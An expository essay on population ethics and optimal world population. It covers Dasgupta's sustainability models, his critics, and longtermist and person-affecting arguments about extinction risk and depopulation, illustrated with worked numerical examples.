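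How people share natural resources can make this worse. For example, ten households of four people might live off a common that yields 100 units a year. If each household gets a fixed tenth of the yield, a fifth member reduces consumption in that household from 2.5 units per person to 2. If the village instead divides the yield equally among everyone, consumption per person falls only to 2.44, and the other nine households bear most of the loss.

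Dasgupta and the philosopher S. J. Beard work out the general case in *Optimum Population, Global Inequality, and Environmental Constraints*. In their model, equal fixed shares lead separate households to the optimum without central direction, while shares that grow with family size lead to too many births.

Dasgupta and Beard needed an explanation like this because their basic model implies that richer households will have more children, whereas poorer ones usually do. Besides property rights, they consider unequal wealth and differences in how societies value possible children. The last of these is hard to test without a measure of m that isn't derived from family size. They nevertheless conclude that we should not simply leave the differences alone, and that there are good reasons to encourage changes that serve humanity's long-term interest.

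### A stock that regenerates

The other half of Dasgupta's later work concerns how much the biosphere can supply. *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* (Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett, 2021) treats the biosphere as a stock, S, that renews itself at a rate G(S), much as a fishery does. Humanity's demand on it, the ecological footprint, is Ny/α, where N is population, y is output per head and α is the efficiency with which people turn nature's goods and services into output. When demand exceeds G(S), the stock shrinks, and below some point a smaller stock also regenerates less.

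The Global Footprint Network, a research group, estimates that demand rose from about equal to the sustainable supply in the late 1960s to 1.7 times that supply in 2019. Another set of estimates indicates that natural capital per head fell by nearly 40 per cent between 1992 and 2014, while produced capital per head doubled. Dasgupta and his co-authors stress that all these data are crude.

The simplest population estimate in *Time and the Generations* comes from a chapter that Dasgupta wrote with his daughter Aisha Dasgupta. Cafaro explains the arithmetic in *What is the optimal human population?*, an article for the advocacy group The Overpopulation Project. World output was about $110 trillion a year and demand on the biosphere was 60 per cent too high, so roughly $70 trillion would be sustainable. That would give 3.5 billion people $20,000 each, or 7 billion people $10,000. The Dasguptas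 chose $20,000 because surveys in wealthy countries found no link between income and reported happiness above that level.

This calculation ignores people's contribution to output. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that output rises with the square root of the number of workers, and fit the formula to 2019, when 7.8 billion people, 3 billion of them of working age, produced $120 trillion. They take demand to be 1.5 times the sustainable level and reduce the combined stock of natural and produced capital by a third. At $20,000 per person, they report a sustainable population of 3.3 billion, though their printed inputs give a figure closer to 3.1 billion.

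The chosen living standard matters even more in this version. Halving it to $10,000 quadruples the sustainable population, to about 12 billion, because the additional people add to output. Doubling it to $40,000 reduces the sustainable population to 0.8 billion. Using the network's figure of 1.7 instead of 1.5 lowers the estimate at $20,000 to about 2.7 billion.

The same paper finds that 9 billion people could live sustainably on $11,840 each, which seems inconsistent with its own formula for the footprint. Nine billion people at that standard would produce about $107 trillion, and at current efficiency, which the paper assumes, they would still need 1.3 Earths. If demand is proportional to output, the sustainable total is $80 trillion, or about $8,900 each. The paper's figure is higher because its model allows extra labour to make up for part of the lost capital.

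### From a sustainable population to an optimal one

These figures estimate how many people could have a given comfortable living standard. They are not optima in the sense of Sidgwick or Meade, because finding an optimum also requires a zero level and a value for m. Cafaro reports that under a range of plausible assumptions the book's theory gives between 0.5 and 5 billion people.

To make the dependence explicit, Dasgupta and Beard use the formula B − 1/c for well-being, assume that each generation replaces itself, and set the zero level at $1,500 a year. They guess that m is about 0.05 because parents in rich countries devote far more to the children they have than to the thought of children they might have had. The first and fourth rows below are their results, and the others apply their formulas to different inputs.

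| Weight on possible people (m) | Zero level | Optimal consumption per head | Optimal population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | $3,000 | 80 billion |
| 0.5 | $1,500 | $3,750 | 51 billion |
| 0.1 | $1,500 | $9,750 | 7.6 billion |
| 0.05 | $1,500 | $17,250 | 2.4 billion |
| 0.05 | $750 | $8,625 | 9.7 billion |
| 0.05 | $3,000 | $34,500 | 0.6 billion |

A reader who accepts the theory and all the environmental data could therefore think the world has three times too many people or about the right number, depending on whether a possible person counts for a twentieth or a tenth. The difference between those weights is too small to settle from family behaviour. The curvature of the well-being function is also uncertain, because Dasgupta and Beard take it from studies of how people behave towards risk, a kind of evidence Maskin doubts.

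### Numbers, technology and institutions

Many critics think population size is the wrong thing to look at. Harcourt (2020), in *Unravelling the ‘P’ Word in Environment and Development*, complains that Dasgupta's models have no countries and no diversity of peoples, and that he does not translate their results back into the messy world they came from. Drawing on Lyla Mehta's work, she argues that scarcity often depends on who has access to resources, and that debates about population pay little attention to agribusiness, mining and timber companies. The criticism fits the global estimates well but is less fair to the work on common property, where the rules of access determine how many children people have.

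Dasgupta's most direct reply concerns consumption in rich countries. In *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?*, an annex to the book edition of his UK Treasury review of the economics of biodiversity, Dasgupta (2024) imagines 1.5 billion people in mostly rich countries cutting their incomes from $40,000 to $20,000. Demand would fall from 1.6 Earths to 1.2, which is still too much. But lowering the living standards of a fifth of humanity would then remove two-thirds of the overshoot, so the example supports the critics nearly as much as it supports him.

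Sharing income more equally might not help the biosphere. Comparing 136 countries, Dasgupta and colleagues find that the footprint per person rises with income, but less than proportionally. On their curve, if two countries with equal populations and incomes per head of $10,000 and $40,000 both moved to $25,000, their combined footprint would grow by about 5 per cent. The curve also implies that halving a country's income per head would reduce its footprint by only a quarter, which is a problem for the population estimates because they assume that demand is proportional to output.

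Better technology could also close the gap by raising α. Dasgupta and colleagues calculate that efficiency would have had to improve by 10 per cent a year to close it by 2030 with output growing as before, compared with the 3.5 per cent a year achieved in recent decades. Even with no growth in output and almost no further damage to nature, efficiency would have had to improve by 5.5 per cent a year. These rates depend heavily on the deadline and would be lower for a slower transition.

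Dasgupta's deeper argument is that nature's low price skews invention. Much of nature is free to use, and governments subsidise its exploitation by $4 to 6 trillion a year, so firms have good reason to invent ways of saving labour and machinery but little reason to invent ways of saving forests or fish. In the annex he accepts that if people had to pay something like nature's full social value, technology might change so much that our descendants could live better than the average person does now. This concedes much to the critics, because it makes the sustainable population depend on institutions. He also says the 3.3 billion figure is less a prescription than a sign of how quickly humanity has overstrained nature.

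Dasgupta (2022), in *The Economics of Biodiversity*, an afterword to the review, still objects that neither the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals nor the recent climate and biodiversity summits considered what 10 billion people might mean for the biosphere. He writes that sub-Saharan Africa produces only 3 to 4 per cent of world output and is not responsible for the global overshoot. But its population may grow from 1.2 billion to 4 billion by 2100, he adds, and Africans themselves would suffer from the damage to local ecosystems. He thinks reproductive habits can change faster than people suppose. In Taiwan, births per woman fell from 4 in 1970 to 2.1 in 1984.

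Other economists who put environmental limits into their models have reached quite different answers. *Optimal Population and Sustainable Growth Under Environmental Constraints* (2025) puts the optimum at 3 to 5 billion people, but its model includes a pollution threshold beyond which population growth collapses. Eden and Kuruc (2023) start, as Dasgupta does, from a renewable resource with a tipping point, which can supply a constant flow of services whatever the size of the population. They estimate that at present numbers a larger population would go with higher income per head, and that the optimum is plausibly "quite large". If they are right, the trade-off between numbers and living standards that Dasgupta's estimates rely on does not yet apply.

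The answer changes again if the resource cannot renew itself. Lawson and Spears show in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints* that when the future is discounted only slightly, a planner who cares more about total well-being may want fewer people today than one who cares more about the average. A smaller population today leaves more of the resource for later generations.

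## How many people over all time: longtermist arguments about future population, 2003 to 2026

The Sidgwick-Meade rule sets only the number of people alive at once, so it can't be used to weigh fewer people now against more people later. Anyone who follows Sidgwick in giving happiness the same weight whenever it occurs has to count everybody who will ever live. In *Climate change and optimum population* (2017), the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls the number of people alive at once the "instantaneous population" and the number who ever live the "timeless population".

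A smaller population can add up to more lives over all time if it lasts longer. If each person lives 80 years, a population of ten billion lasting a thousand years amounts to 125 billion lives, while one of five billion lasting three thousand years amounts to 187.5 billion.

### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in choosing what to do now. Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that each star in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, and calculated that every second of delay in settling them loses about a hundred trillion potential lives. He concluded that a utilitarian should still care much more about safety than about speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody can realistically change the date of settlement by more than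 decades. By his estimate, cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

Greaves and William MacAskill make a more general case in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, first circulated in 2019. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones that do most for the far future, meaning more than a century ahead. One premise is that the future may hold vastly more people than the present. Their main estimate is 10^24 people, and their much more cautious one is 10^14. They also assume that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs, and that some present actions have predictable, lasting effects. Critics often attack this last premise because the effects of most actions seem to fade.

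Some longtermist arguments do not depend on the total view. If trillions of people will live whatever we do, an average utilitarian also has reason to care how well they live. The total view, or something close to it, is needed when the choice affects how many people there will be, as with extinction and population size.

Suppose humanity lasts a million years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living 80 years. That makes 125 trillion lives. Adding ten billion extra people for one century adds 12.5 billion lives. If the larger population also raises the risk of early extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss is one ten-thousandth of 125 trillion, or 12.5 billion lives, which cancels the gain.

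The example assumes that all these lives are equally good, that the population returns to ten billion after the century, and that extinction would come early enough to lose nearly everything. It also treats a tiny chance of an enormous loss as just as bad as a certain loss of the same expected size, which many people doubt. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on how good the future would be. If the average future life fell below the zero level, survival would be a loss on the total view.

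The assumption that humanity will last a million years matters just as much. With a constant risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last that long only if the risk is 1 in 10,000 per century.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Expected lives gained by cutting the risk now by 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 125 trillion | 12.5 billion |
| 0.1% | 12.5 trillion | 1.25 billion |
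| 1% | 1.25 trillion | 125 million |
| 10% | 125 billion | 12.5 million |

With a risk of 10 per cent per century, the extra ten billion people are worth a thousand times as much as the cut in risk. David Thorstad argued more generally in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think extinction is likely this century cannot also claim that preventing it has astronomical value, unless they expect the danger to fall sharply afterwards and stay low.

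### Adding up a future with no fixed end

The totals in the table are finite, but a total utilitarian needs a reason to expect a finite total. If the expected total were infinite, another century of good lives would not increase it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had argued that a complete ranking of endless streams of well-being can meet some modest conditions only if it gives distant generations less weight. Kenneth Arrow accepted this as a strong argument for discounting.

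Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, reply with a result that builds on Peter Hammond's earlier work. Let p(i) be the probability that person i, in a numbered list of everyone who might ever live, comes into existence. Someone who never exists counts as zero. Suppose that the value of every life lies between −B and B. Then person i changes the expected total by at most B × p(i), and all the possible people together change it by at most B × N, where N is the sum of the probabilities, which equals the expected number of people. So if N is finite, the expected total is also finite and is the same whatever order the people are added in.

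The condition on N is stronger than it looks, because N can be infinite even if extinction is certain eventually. If the chance of surviving to century t were 1/t and population stayed constant, N would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. A steady extinction risk of 1 per cent a century makes N finite if population is stable, but not if it grows by 2 per cent a century, because each century's expected population would then be 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times the last.

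The result supports "extinction discounting", which weights each generation's well-being only by the probability that it will exist. At an extinction risk of 1 per cent a century, people born a thousand years from now still count 90 per cent as much as people born today. A pure discount rate of 2 per cent a year would halve the weight of a life that starts 35 years from now.

Longtermists can take only limited comfort from this. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, treat extinction risk as coming from events that human action hardly affects, such as a supervolcano or the ageing of the sun, whereas longtermists care most about risks that people can change. The proof also applies to those risks if every option has a finite expected population. However, a finite total can still be so large that remote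 possibilities dominate every decision, and the proof does not make that easier to accept.

### Spreading the same lives over more time

Greaves disputes an argument that campaigners for a smaller population often make, that fewer people would emit less carbon. Peak warming, Greaves argues, depends almost entirely on how much carbon dioxide people emit over all time, and hardly at all on when they emit it. Ten billion people who each emit 4 tonnes a year for 50 years produce 2 trillion tonnes, and so do five billion who emit at that rate for 100 years. Greaves calls this "population spreading": the same number of people live, in the same order and with the same lifetime emissions, but with longer gaps between births, so the world warms more slowly but eventually reaches the same temperature.

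Emissions would stop once clean technology replaced fossil fuels, but people have to develop that technology, and half as many people might take twice as long.

Greaves nevertheless thinks that a smaller population would probably help, for less obvious reasons. Sun and wind supply energy at a rate that does not depend on how many people there are. If each person uses 4 units of energy a year, and existing panels and turbines provide 10 billion units a year, then ten billion people need 30 billion units of fossil energy a year, or 1.5 trillion over 50 years. Five billion people need 10 billion units a year, or 1 trillion over 100 years, which is a third less for the same number of lives.

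Slower warming also leaves more time to adapt. Rodents can shift their range by about 12 kilometres a decade and trees by about 1, while climate zones could easily move by 10 to 20. Testing a new crop takes a growing season regardless of population size. The effect on research is less clear. A smaller population could do more of its research in sequence, building on earlier results, but it might be able to spare a smaller share of its people for research. Greaves thinks cumulative emissions would fall overall, but describes this view as a guess.

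### Would more people make extinction more likely?

For a total utilitarian, the number of people who live over all time may matter more than food or living standards. In *Extinction risk and population ethics*, Greaves (2016) says that many popular arguments for a smaller population assume the average view. One of Greaves's examples is an economist's claim that the world is overpopulated because people eat an average of 29 grams of animal protein a day, when 40 would be ideal. A total utilitarian could accept those figures and still want more people.

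Population size might affect extinction risk by changing how much each person consumes, but Greaves finds the direction unclear at both steps. More people could make each person richer through economies of scale, or poorer by dividing limited resources further. Richer societies might build more dangerous technologies, and poorer ones might fight over the remaining resources.

A second mechanism depends on which kinds of progress a larger population speeds up. Greaves supposes that most of the danger comes from new technology and that good institutions reduce it. Scientific progress probably scales roughly with the number of people, whereas institutional progress depends more on time, since laws and habits of cooperation take years to settle whatever the population. Doubling the population for 50 years might then produce a century's worth of discoveries with little more than 50 years' worth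 of institutional progress to handle them.

Whether a larger population at any one time leads to more lives over all time depends on the source of extinction risk. If the risk comes from nature, at 1 per cent a century, the expected number of future lives is 1.25 trillion with ten billion people alive at a time and half that with five billion, so the larger population is better. If the risk comes entirely from discoveries, halving the population halves the risk per century, and the expected number is 1.25 trillion in both cases. The smaller population leads to more expected lives only if institutions also catch up with the discoveries. Greaves does not regard the argument for a smaller population as conclusive, and it seems weaker where the research that creates dangers also finds protection against them.

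### What fewer people would mean

Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, complains that debates about population count the costs of extra people but not the benefits. Unlike a hammer, which serves one user, a song, a vaccine design or a better voting system can serve everyone, so its value grows with the number of people who can use it. More people also produce more of these things. Ord allows for diminishing returns, but points out that a population twice as large could instead produce as many ideas as today's with each researcher and artist working half as many hours.

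Ord also counts the value of the extra lives to the people who live them. Campaigners speak casually of a population smaller by a billion. Ord points out that fewer than a billion people have ever lived in Britain and Ireland, and asks whether nothing would have been lost if those islands had stayed empty. He adds that people could exceed many resource limits by changing how they live, for example by eating less meat. He concludes only that nobody has properly added up the benefits and harms of a larger population, and does not claim that the world has too few people.

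Greaves's distinction complicates the comparison with Britain and Ireland. Having a billion fewer people this century reduces the total number who ever live only if later births don't make up the difference. They could if a smaller population lasted longer.

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that falling birth rates will cause world population to peak within decades, and that it may then fall about as steeply as it rose. Chappell (2025) reports in *Debate depopulation matters* that, on that path, fewer than 150 billion people would ever be born. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research group, estimates that about 117 billion have been born so far.

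Suppose 4 billion people are born over the next generation, and women have 1.6 children each, when about 2.1 would keep numbers steady. Each generation is then 76 per cent as large as the last, and all future births add up to 4/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 billion. Compared with 125 trillion, that is hardly different from extinction. A temporary fall would matter far less. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* compares the proportional loss a disaster causes in the long run with the loss it causes at first. If population recovers, no disaster short of extinction is as bad on this measure.

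So a longtermist needs to know whether low fertility would last. Spears and Geruso note that lifetime births per woman have fallen below 1.9 in 26 countries and have not risen back above replacement in any of them. But a few decades in countries that influence one another is weak evidence about the next thousand years. Some communities still have large families, and their share of the population tends to grow. If women in such a group have four children each and 60 per cent of the children keep to its ways, each generation is about 14 per cent larger than the last. If they have three, it is about 14 per cent smaller. Spears, Geruso and several colleagues showed in 2022 that passing on a preference for large families does not guarantee growth, since the large families may themselves become smaller. Still, over a million years, one group that kept growing would be enough to end the decline.

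Fewer people could also mean fewer ideas. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones models knowledge as the product of research by people. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year does only as much research in its whole future as a constant population does in its first hundred years. Suppose knowledge now grows by 1 per cent a year, and each time it doubles, a further 1 per cent gain takes eight times as much research. A constant population would then raise knowledge by 59 per cent in a century and continue to add to it, while the shrinking population's total gain would approach 59 per cent but never exceed it.

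The model holds the share of people doing research fixed, though many talented people today never get the chance to do it. It also leaves out research by machines, which would make new ideas depend less on population. A smaller population also has more land and capital per person, which is probably why living standards in Europe rose after the Black Death. Chappell thinks the disagreement over depopulation comes down to whether people on average benefit others more than they harm them, and whether their lives have value in themselves. Spears and Geruso answer yes to both. They want population to stabilise, but without coercion. They also argue that depopulation would come too late to do much about climate change.

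Other critics distrust population ethics itself. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for having children, partly on the grounds that they grow up to pay taxes and develop new ideas, but opposes any limits on contraception or abortion. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, replies that nobody can calculate effects so far ahead, and that population ethics encourages an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices. The worry about reproductive choices has a basis, since Edgeworth proposed stopping people with little capacity for happiness from having children. But one reader replied to Schliesser that environmental ethics involves a similar interest in what people consume, and few would drop it for that reason.

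### If extra lives add little

On the average view, the absence of future people is not a loss in itself. Suppose the 117 billion people born so far have an average well-being of 5. If 125 trillion more live at 6, the average over all time rises to almost 6, so survival is good. If they live at 4, the average falls to almost 4, and extinction would have been better, even though all those lives are worth living. Either way, most of the change in the average comes early, so a future of a hundred million years has almost the same value as one of a million.

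But average utilitarians should care a great deal about how well future people live, since nearly everyone counted in the average would be a future person. Raising each future person's well-being by one unit would raise the average by almost one unit, while doing the same for the 8 billion people now alive would raise it by less than a ten-thousandth of a unit.

The average view has to average over everyone who ever lives, because averaging only over the living would count it as an improvement if people with below-average lives died sooner. Ord points out that including past people makes a couple's reason to have a child depend on how well people lived in the distant past, and he knows of no philosopher who still defends the average view. A compromise is to let each extra life add less value the more people there have already been. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that these "variable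 value" theories behave like the total view when numbers are small and like the average view when they are large. With 117 billion people already born, the next trillion might add very little value.

Person-affecting views go further, holding that something can be better only if it is better for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson described himself as "neutral about making happy people". On these views, extinction would be bad mainly for the people it killed. If it would kill 8 billion people, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, which is still a large number but far smaller than the 12.5 billion.

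Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, explain a problem with neutrality that Broome identified. Suppose, as neutrality implies, that adding a person with a well-being of 8 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person with a well-being of 100. Then the two additions are equally good, although 100 is better for that person and worse for no one. A defender of neutrality can say instead that worlds with different numbers of people are not comparable. Greaves replies that a million extremely happy people are surely better than a million and one extremely miserable ones. A more limited kind of incomparability might be consistent with that example, but it would leave some choices about population undecided.

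Longtermism does not need the full total view either. *Saving lives vs creating lives* suggests that our reasons to create any particular person are weak but can together add up to an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction. If creating a life counted for a thousandth as much as it does on the total view, the 12.5 billion expected lives would count as 12.5 million, still well above 800,000.

### Dasgupta on human extinction

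The weight Dasgupta gives possible people would not by itself rule out longtermism. He guesses that this weight is a twentieth, so 12.5 billion expected lives would still count as 625 million. But he leaves decisions about future population size to later generations, and he looks for reasons other than the loss of possible lives to explain why extinction would be bad.

In *On Natural Capital* (2026), in the passage published as Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*, Dasgupta calls it "cold and impersonal" to measure the loss from extinction by the well-being of everyone who would not exist. He draws instead on the writer Jonathan Schell, who argued during the Cold War that people who learned there would be no one after them would find their own lives devalued. An artist, for example, works on the assumption that later people will see the work. Most people leave no lasting art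 or science, but they pass on stories, values and family rituals, and he thinks that children make these last. In his view, future people therefore benefit us, and each generation is a trustee that receives culture, knowledge and nature from the one before on the understanding that it will pass them on, with changes to suit the times.

This makes extinction a grave loss even if we don't add up the value of trillions of future lives. It also lets Dasgupta treat the extinction risks we cause as morally worse than those we cannot control, whereas the total view treats losses of the same size as equally bad, whatever their cause. But the loss Schell describes falls on people who know or fear that the end is near. It hardly grows if humanity would otherwise have lasted ten million years rather than one million, and an extinction that took everyone by surprise might not devalue anyone's life beforehand.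 The trustee's duty partly addresses this problem, since a generation that let its inheritance perish would have failed in that duty even if no one felt the loss.

A trustee has no particular reason to want more people alive at once. Maskin reads Dasgupta as wanting a much smaller world population so that humanity can have a long and happy future, which would suit many longtermists. But the motive Dasgupta describes may not keep the population steady. A couple can pass on their stories and rituals to one child about as well as to three, and if every couple had only one, each generation would be half the size of the last.
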